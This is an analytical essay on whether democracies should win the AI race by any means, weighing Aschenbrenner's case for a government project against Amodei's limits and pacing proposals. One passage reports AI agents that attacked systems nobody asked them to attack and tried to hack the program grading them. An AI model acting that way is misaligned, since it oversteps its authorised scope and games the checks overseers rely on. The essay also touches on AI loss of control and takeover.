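# Must democracies win the AI race by any means? The argument and its costs to democracy

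## What the argument claims and where the tension lies

The lead argument is that democracies must be first in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the consequences of an autocracy being first are unacceptable. Politicians, AI companies and security analysts make it, mostly in the United States and mostly with China in mind. TIME reported that in July 2025 President Donald Trump promised the country would "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Trump's administration had unlawfully punished the AI company Anthropic in the name of national security. A month later, however, an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law.

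The conflict between the promise and the ruling has a cause that goes beyond one administration. People who make the lead argument want a democracy in front because its voters can remove the people in charge, its courts can overrule them, and its critics can speak. Some of the quickest ways to get in front weaken those same checks. Measures that take decisions away from public scrutiny, legislatures, courts or competition are undemocratic means, even when a democratic government adopts them lawfully.

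### What the contest is over

The AI systems at issue are frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models available at the time. The companies that train them are called frontier labs. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner puts the American labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Other frontier labs include Meta and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

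Training a model takes compute, which means both the chips and data centers and the amount of calculation they supply. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Chips are hard to make and a government can stop them at a border, whereas weights are a file that a lab can guard or publish. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, objects to Chinese labs publishing their weights because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

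The lead argument is partly about today's models, which already find software flaws that a hostile state could exploit. But its most alarming versions are about superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, or about AI close enough to that level to change who holds power in the world.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI may give decisive power to whoever has it first.
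2. Someone will get it first, whether or not the democracies try.
3. An autocracy in first place would be far worse than a democracy in first place.
4. Therefore democracies are right to take the measures that secure the lead.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) trace the reasoning behind the first premise, which they call the dominance doctrine. In their account, AI systems at some point do most AI research. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace of progress, so even a small gap between the leader and everyone else widens by itself. The leader uses its lead to develop weapons and defenses, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and can then easily disarm its rivals. This gives it a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on every rival.

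Many people who want a democratic lead claim less than this. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* speaks of a race for "global dominance", but the prize it describes is setting global standards and gaining economic and security benefits. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line. The company expects a continuing contest and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI gives no decisive advantage, the winner cannot dominate the losers, who may catch up in time. Coming second would then be a setback, and avoiding a setback justifies much less than avoiding a catastrophe.

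The second premise claims that very powerful AI is feasible soon and that a rival is trying to build it or will. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, show that its supporters see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced. Holding back then seems to benefit the rival. This reasoning is weaker if one country's choice to race makes the other more likely to race, as the two philosophers believe it does.

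Anthropic offers a mechanism for the third premise. Authoritarian rule has always depended on people to watch, arrest and punish other people, which has limited its reach. Powerful AI may remove that dependence. The defense analyst Paul Scharre makes a broader version of the claim in *Four Battlegrounds*, warning of a creeping "techno-authoritarianism" if democracies fail to lead together and shape the rules. In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of the book, Siddarth (2023) accepts much of Scharre's program but finds little in it about how the public would get any say over the technology.

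Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate a self-interested version of the argument from a moral one. A country that races out of self-interest needs to believe only that a rival's victory would endanger it, while one that claims to race for freedom everywhere needs the stronger belief that its own victory would be much better for the world. Most public statements of the lead argument use the moral version.

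### The missing premise

Premises 1 to 3 are about which country comes first. They leave open how that country governs itself once it has won, and the conclusion does not follow without a further premise:

5. The winner is still a democracy afterwards.

Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether a state that won an AI race could keep its own internal stability. The recent record of democracies in general also gives no grounds for assuming that they will stay democratic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), drawing on the V-Dem project's ratings of political systems, counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies. These figures cover the whole world and do not yield a forecast for the United States, but they show that countries can stop being democracies without losing an AI race.

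AI adds its own routes to that result. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson, a researcher, worries that AI companies could use superintelligent systems to undermine democratic processes and that governments could seize such systems for authoritarian purposes.

The third premise makes the missing one harder to take for granted. If repression has always needed many willing enforcers, then soldiers and police officers who refuse orders are a check on power in democracies too. A technology that makes them unnecessary in Beijing would also do so in Washington, leaving law, elections and the conduct of officials as the remaining protection. Anthropic appears to recognize this risk. According to the court's order, the company argued during its contract talks with the Pentagon that existing law was not written to address the kind of surveillance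 of Americans that AI allows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to lead but also wants absolute limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

A defender of the lead argument can reasonably reply that the missing premise need not be certain. A democracy that relaxes its rules under pressure may restore them later, but it may never get that chance if it loses to a dominant autocracy. The strength of this reply depends on which rules are relaxed and how far.

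### Four kinds of means

Secrecy keeps facts from the people who would otherwise judge a decision, so its harm to democracy depends on what is hidden and from whom. Keeping model weights from foreign spies does the public almost no harm, since voters have no use for the weights. Secrecy does more harm when it covers the rules officials apply to companies. Conner reports that in August 2026 the administration finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it, so neither the public nor a competing lab can check whether officials apply it evenly.

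Export controls require a government license to provide certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Officials in the executive branch decide what needs a license and who gets one. The legislature and the press can scrutinize a published rule about chip sales, with criteria anyone can read, much more easily than an order to a single company about its own product.

Emergency powers let the executive act without a new vote of the legislature by declaring an emergency or invoking national security. Their severity depends on how long they last and whether the target gets a hearing before they take effect. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two such powers in one meeting. He would either blacklist the company as a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without its restrictions on use. A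 judge noted that the threats contradicted each other, since the second would have treated the company as essential to national security.

Power over AI can become concentrated in a few firms without any government order. The cost of compute can cause this, and governments can add to it through contracts, permits and lenient competition policy. Citizens then have less choice among suppliers, and some decisions move from citizens into private hands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the ruling for Anthropic but complained in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that, because Congress had not legislated, the military and one company were settling in closed-door contract talks how far AI may be used to watch Americans. Three competing labs are less worrying in this respect than a single national champion would be. In *Is AI Good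 for Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) urge everyone who worries about the AI arms race to resist the concentration of power as well.

### Whom a measure binds, and who can undo it

A ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese labs targets a rival and costs American chipmakers some sales, but it barely changes what Americans may say, read or build with AI. Domestic surveillance and rules about which models the public may use, by contrast, constrain citizens. The lead argument most directly supports measures aimed at rivals, because the danger it describes comes from abroad.

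A measure's legal category is a poor guide to its effect, because a government can use the same legal tool to restrict foreign rivals or its own companies and citizens. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and everyone, including the American public, lost access to them.

Lawfulness is also a poor guide, because a statute or constitutional power can permit a measure without making it accountable, which requires that people outside the executive can learn of it, contest it and reverse it. Conner's position illustrates the difference. He allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that Congress never explicitly authorized the wider system of approvals that grew up around it, and he asks for mandatory disclosure,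 access to courts and a possible congressional override.

The blacklisting of Anthropic is accountable in at least one way, since judges have examined it. They would have nothing to examine if a company quietly complied with an unpublished request. The judges disagree about whether the blacklisting was lawful. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a 2–1 majority found it reasonable, given the company's refusal to allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

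### A simple model

The formula below, an illustration with invented numbers, helps show where people who accept most of the premises still disagree.

Value = p[q + (1 − q)u] + (1 − p)w

- p is the chance that the democracy leads.
- q is the chance that, having taken the lead, it keeps its checks on power.
- u is the value of a lead held by a former democracy, one that has lost those checks.
- w is the value of an autocracy's lead.

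A lead held by a working democracy counts as 1, and w starts at 0, so u measures where one held by a former democracy falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose that p is 0.7, q is 0.9 and u is 0.2. The square bracket comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92, and the total is 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.644. If the government then adopts a measure that raises p to 0.8 but cuts q to 0.75, the bracket falls to 0.80 and the total to 0.640. The country is more likely to win, but the expected result is slightly worse. If u is 0.6 instead, the same measure raises the total from 0.672 to 0.720.

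| u | w | Total without the measure | Total with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.720 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.820 |

The numbers are made up, so a gap of 0.004 means little, but the change of sign matters. With w at 0, it happens when u is about 0.23. Two people can agree that an autocracy's lead would be terrible and still disagree about the measure. One who thinks a former democracy would be nearly as bad as any other autocracy should reject it, while one who thinks a former democracy would still be much better should accept it. At a u of 0.6, the second person should keep accepting it until q falls to 0.6.

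The last row of the table shows what happens if losing the race would be less than terrible. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He also expects AI to spread through armies and economies over many years, as electricity did, which would leave more time to respond. Both points are reasons to set w higher, which reduces the gain from raising p.

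Much of the disagreement, however, is about how particular means change p and q. A measure that raised p to 0.8 and left q unchanged would raise the total in the first example from 0.644 to 0.736, and supporters of chip controls believe the controls would do roughly this. Anthropic goes further and suggests that a comfortable lead protects good government, because officials in a close race become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that fear in both American parties, where it has become a powerful argument against AI rules. In *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, von Thun and Stienon reach the opposite conclusion from Anthropic and argue that policy built around "winning" itself threatens the values the technology is supposed to defend. Some means could also lower both p and q, such as a government shutting one of its own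 leading labs out of military work.

The formula assumes that somebody ends up in control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes this. It argues against racing partly because at most one party can win, and that party may not be the United States, a risk the formula already includes. It also warns of nuclear instability and of humanity losing control of AI altogether, which the formula leaves out. Accounting for loss of control would require adding another outcome, plausibly worse than an autocracy's lead, and a measure that raised p by speeding up development could make that outcome more likely.

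## The case for doing whatever it takes to lead

People who oppose an AI race often point to the danger of losing control of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes that danger seriously too, but thinks it is a reason for the democracies to lead by a wide margin. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes the fullest case for an all-out American effort. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up such an effort, credits him with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work.

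### Why a lead of months might be enough

Aschenbrenner's argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, is similar to the dominance doctrine, but he is more specific about how fast AI could improve. He thinks that once AI systems do the AI research, they could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, a jump known as an intelligence explosion. The leading country would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers and could do decades of military research in a few years.

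He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a gap matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, 20,000 to 50,000 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

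He thinks nuclear weapons would not save the loser. Better sensors could find submarines that are now too quiet to detect, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He is less sure about a lead of only months, but calls it "plausible" that such a lead would be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

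The Gulf War is an imperfect comparison. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and trained its soldiers to use, whereas a country with a better AI model would still have to turn the model's designs into equipment. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building, but someone would have to build the first robot factories. The hacking scenario avoids this problem, so the claim about months depends heavily on it.

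Like Anthropic, he believes that a dictator with AI would no longer need people willing to enforce his rule. He adds that such a dictatorship could be permanent, since an obedient robot army would never stage a coup. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and so he trusts systems that can experiment and correct their errors.

The lead is also meant to leave time for safety. With a two-month lead, he argues, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point or move much of its compute to safety research. He considers an early treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. But once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and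 a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of winning, wants a lead large enough to allow slowing down, and he expects the race to end in an agreement. The weakness of this plan is that China would get its guarantees only after it had lost, and Aschenbrenner himself expects enormous incentives to strike first while the outcome is still open.

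### Locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete because it can build faster than the United States and steal from its labs. In a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and power may limit the largest data centers more than chips do. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he describes two targets for theft, model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He thinks these secrets may soon give the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

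Aschenbrenner proposes data centers that are cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material, and know only what their own task required. They would also accept constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The government could threaten leakers with prison, which no company can do. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who believes that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program, if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent.

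He responds to the objection that all this would slow research by saying that labs face a collective action problem. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors. But if every American lab accepts it, the country keeps most of its edge over China, which is much better than having everything stolen. This is a good argument for binding every lab to the same security standard, but it doesn't justify keeping the standard secret, since Congress could pass one in public.

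Most of these restrictions would fall on a small number of researchers, who would also be the first to know if a model was dangerous or an official gave an unlawful order. A lockdown that protects democracy would therefore have to give them a safe way to reach Congress or a court.

### Why the state would take over

Aschenbrenner draws the political conclusion in *The Project* and predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government need not formally nationalize the labs, and he compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

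Security is one reason he thinks this must happen, and control over the technology is another. He finds it absurd to leave superintelligence to a startup, because a chief executive with sole control of such a weapon might be able to overthrow the government. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. He is not confident that the government would do well, but he is confident that the alternatives are worse, whichever administration is in office.

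Aschenbrenner writes, "My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," meaning he is predicting the project and not necessarily recommending it. That is hard to accept, because he also calls the project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essays, objects that his account is "performative" because describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. The risk is real, though it would be difficult to show how much one set of essays changed what governments did.

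He discusses checks on the project briefly. He trusts the constitution, the courts, and norms such as "generals refusing to follow illegal orders", which have been tested over centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. In a footnote he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. He advises against repeating this and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. Allied countries that joined the project would, he says, provide a further check. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how any of it would work.

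Aschenbrenner trusts generals to refuse illegal orders, but in his chapter on China he warns that superintelligence would give a dictator machine forces that never refuse. An American president could have the same forces, and Aschenbrenner does not resolve this contradiction.

### What has happened to the forecasts

Aschenbrenner gave dates, so readers can check some of his predictions. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, an intelligence explosion to be underway by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on track. The political forecasts were not on track, since the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition.

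His deadline for the government project has not passed, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. He was right that national security officials would take a much larger role. The framework the administration finalized in August 2026 is even "voluntary", the word he had put in quotation marks. But officials have dealt with the labs one at a time, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, whereas in his scenario it would have recruited the company.

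In June 2024 he also predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the labs improved their security. That forecast is harder to judge, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. But American labs were still ahead in 2026 without the merger he thought necessary. This counts against his claim that a single project is the only way to stay ahead, although he could answer that the hardest part of the contest is yet to come.

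### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also proposed a government program. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) first recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", which would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, and the second is close to superintelligence.

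The commission wants Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wants the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority level, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Officials would then have a large say in who gets scarce chips and equipment.

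*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, argues that a country with a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where moving first brings an advantage. The commission expects AI to raise productivity and possibly to give one side an edge in a war in the Indo-Pacific. It also describes how seriously China takes the contest. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo defeated China's top player of the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

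These are reasons to want a lead in AI, but the commission recommends a crash program to build AGI, which the report mentions nowhere else. The commission offers no evidence that AGI is near or that a crash program would get there sooner than the labs would. It also does not show that China has such a program. The same chapter puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, compute, cloud services and AI models.

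One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, supplied the missing claim in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint: "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was then a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to militaries. Karp makes the same case more bluntly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". This leaves out the possibility that several countries have AI at once, as they do now. Both men's commercial interest is a reason to ask for the evidence that the report lacks, though it does not make them wrong.

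It is unclear how much of the original Manhattan Project the commission wants to copy. Reuters reported that it stressed partnerships between government and business, which suggests that it had money and urgency in mind more than secrecy. It wants Congress to fund the program, so it is not proposing to bypass the legislature, but it says nothing about oversight once the money is spent. In the same list, the commission wants the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days when it licenses exports to blacklisted companies, but it requests no such reporting for a program to build AGI.

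### The White House version

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 also aims to win, mostly by leaving companies alone. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It would have agencies remove federal rules that hold AI back and steer AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, though it says it does not want to interfere with "prudent laws". It also favors stricter enforcement of chip export controls. People who want to do whatever it takes to lead still disagree about how open the labs should be. The plan encourages American companies to publish model weights, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks that publishing the weights of the most advanced models would hand them to China.

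The plan says that AI must protect free speech. It calls for the government to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". This would not forbid anyone to publish a model, but officials would decide what counts as bias, and companies that depend on federal contracts would have a reason to please them.

President Trump's statements are shorter and give fewer reasons. In September 2026 he said "Whoever Wins AI, Wins" (Bolt, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026). At about the same time, he attacked Dario Amodei for warning about the technology (Mitchell, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*, 2026). A week later he predicted that AI would be bigger than the internet and said he would not stifle it (Bolt, *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*, 2026). He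 also dismissed the idea of robots attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). On September 22, Datoc reported that he had ruled out "globalist" control and promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership (*Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Trump and Aschenbrenner agree that the United States must win, but they want different things from the lead. Aschenbrenner values it largely because it would let the country slow down when the systems became dangerous. Someone who dismisses the danger has no reason to use the lead this way.

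Hardly anyone in this debate means "by any means" literally. Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" comes closest, since it has no stated exceptions, but politicians often talk like this without meaning to suspend the law. Aschenbrenner opposes both leaving superintelligence to private executives and hiding the project from Congress. The commission wants legislation, and the Action Plan leaves some room for the states. None of them proposes to cancel elections or ignore the courts. But they leave open how much of its own system a democracy could give up before winning stopped being worthwhile.

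### Is openness a strength or a handicap?

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, argues that democracies should lead because an open society can correct its mistakes. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy for much the same reason. Correcting a mistake requires people outside the government, such as journalists, judges, rival companies and voters, who can find out about it and force a change. Openness may also help the research itself. In GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar says that researchers explore less when they cannot tell which questions are forbidden and the penalty for asking one is severe.

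If this is right, suspending democracy to win would be self-defeating. The country would lose its ability to notice that the project had gone wrong, which is a main reason for wanting a democracy to lead. Even a partial suspension would make problems harder to notice, because fewer people can check the facts that officials classify.

In *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026), Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, sees openness as a handicap. He observes that scientists and the pope have warned about AI to no effect, legislators are slow, the public suspects that companies calling for regulation want a cartel, and the president dismisses the worries as a hoax. He thinks no American institution has the authority to impose control, and the best hope is that the companies pause by themselves. The Chinese Communist Party, he argues, has that authority and will use it against any AI that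 threatens its dominance.

A reader who accepts this could conclude that a democracy should put someone in charge who can overrule everyone else. But Gardels is writing about who can control AI, not who can build it first. His own evidence suggests that open societies build it very well. He quotes a list of AI threats by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, whose examples of dangerous new hacking ability are two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If openness has not stopped American labs from getting ahead, his argument gives no reason to suspend it to win the race.

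He also understates what an American government can do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos. Its authority did not come from new AI legislation, which supports his complaint that legislators are too slow, but also shows how easily the executive can act in their place.

One weakness of strong central control is that the people in charge may be worried about the wrong thing. Chen's list begins with threats to political security, such as rumors and hostile propaganda. Gardels notes that official Chinese propaganda was meanwhile calling Western warnings about loss of control "fear-mongering". If those warnings are correct, a government that nobody can contradict could be slow to find out.

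## The case for leading within limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of an autocracy with the best AI, but he worries much more about a democratic winner turning powerful AI against its own citizens. He wants firm limits in place before that becomes easy. He has developed this position in a series of essays since October 2024.

### A coalition with a carrot and a stick

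In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy and peace in the same way. If anything, he thinks it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He uses this term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

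Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a paper by the research organization RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share of AI's benefits to offer countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more of the world joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. Zelikow (2024), in a policy paper for the Hoover Institution, also wants the United States to work with allies for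 a democratic advantage, and to plan to defend the coalition as well as itself.

In 2024 Amodei said little about how the coalition's members would themselves stay democratic. He hoped that AI would favor democracy everywhere once democracies controlled the best systems, which assumes they would still be democracies. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had made membership conditional on countries rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards at home. It is hard to see who would enforce this against the United States, because each member would keep full authority over its own affairs and the others would depend heavily on American models.

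### The rule and its hard cases

Amodei's main rule in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is that democracies may defend themselves with AI "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to four uses of AI that he thinks tend to favor autocracies.

He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent them. He writes that the government could probably record everything people say to each other on street corners without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He supports new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In his June essay, he also wants to stop agencies from buying the data that Americans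 share with private companies and analyzing it in bulk.

He worries that an AI assistant used for propaganda could get to know someone over years and gradually shape all of their opinions. He thinks this would be far more powerful than anything on social media today.

Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases for him, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defense, although they are not yet fully autonomous. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. By June he was proposing more specifically that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation, that a court or legal panel might hold an "off switch", and that the government should never use such weapons against Americans. He has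 offered little on strategic advice beyond a call for care and scrutiny.

These proposals partly address a problem that Aschenbrenner left open. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and the proposals would replace that safeguard with a legal check on the machines. But a judge's off switch would help only if the executive could not disconnect it, and Amodei does not explain how to guarantee that.

He also ranks the actors he worries about. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Other autocracies with large data centers come third, though most of these countries cannot build frontier models themselves. AI companies come fourth. He admits that this is awkward for him to say, but warns that a company could use its products to manipulate an enormous number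 of users.

Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack the body itself. Though he does not say so, the comparison also suggests that limits on surveillance could make a democracy less secure, just as drugs that calm an overactive immune system often leave the patient more open to infection. Anyone who adopts his rule should be ready to accept that loss of security, at least sometimes.

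### The same idea in government policy

President Joe Biden combined leadership and limits in a similar way in the month Amodei published his first essay. His National Security Memorandum on AI of October 24, 2024 told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models faster. A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech. It also prohibited them from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and from removing humans from the steps by which a president decides to use nuclear weapons.

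This list is narrower than Amodei's ban on mass surveillance. An agency with another reason to watch a protester could argue that it was not acting "solely" on the protest. A system that analyzed everybody's messages would not single anyone out for exercising a right, so the prohibition might not cover it.

The framework also rested on the president's authority, without a statute of its own. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The same day, he told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind. It is unclear whether the AI memorandum and its framework still bind the agencies. A president can cancel either without a vote in Congress. The First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches, remain in force either way, but Amodei's street-corner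 example shows how much they may still allow.

### How much slower can the leader go?

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that democracies also needed to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

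His remedy is pacing, in which labs continue to train models but deliberately develop frontier AI more slowly than they could, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two of safety work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

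The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside experts, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
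3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei sets a limit on the first two steps. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, China could pull ahead.

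The lead therefore limits how long democracies can delay for safety, but that limit also depends on what Chinese labs do in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 8 months and each month of American delay also delays Chinese labs by half a month. The lead then shrinks by half a month for each month of delay, so the democracies can delay for 16 months before it is gone. In general, a lead of L months allows L/(1 − s) months of delay, where s is the share of each month's delay that passes to the rival.

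Giving up the whole lead would leave the two sides level, which would defeat the purpose of the entente. A government that believed a small lead could be decisive might not want to give up any of it. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers pacing feasible because the real American advantage is in compute.

The proposal won unexpected support. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators too. Employees of several labs had already signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development. The signers included Amodei and senior figures at Google DeepMind, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

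Others objected that the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) was more favorable but insisted that China show matching restraint. That may be difficult to obtain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States will have to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. This is also a problem for the entente, whose final bargain requires China to stop competing.

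### Testing the rule

Amodei's rule can also be applied to cases he did not write it for. Suppose a lab builds a model for the intelligence agencies and the government classifies everything about it. The rule allows this, since democracies have always kept military secrets and Amodei himself wants the coalition to have enough "classified AI compute". Under the rule, the agencies could use the model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks but not to list Americans who dislike the president.

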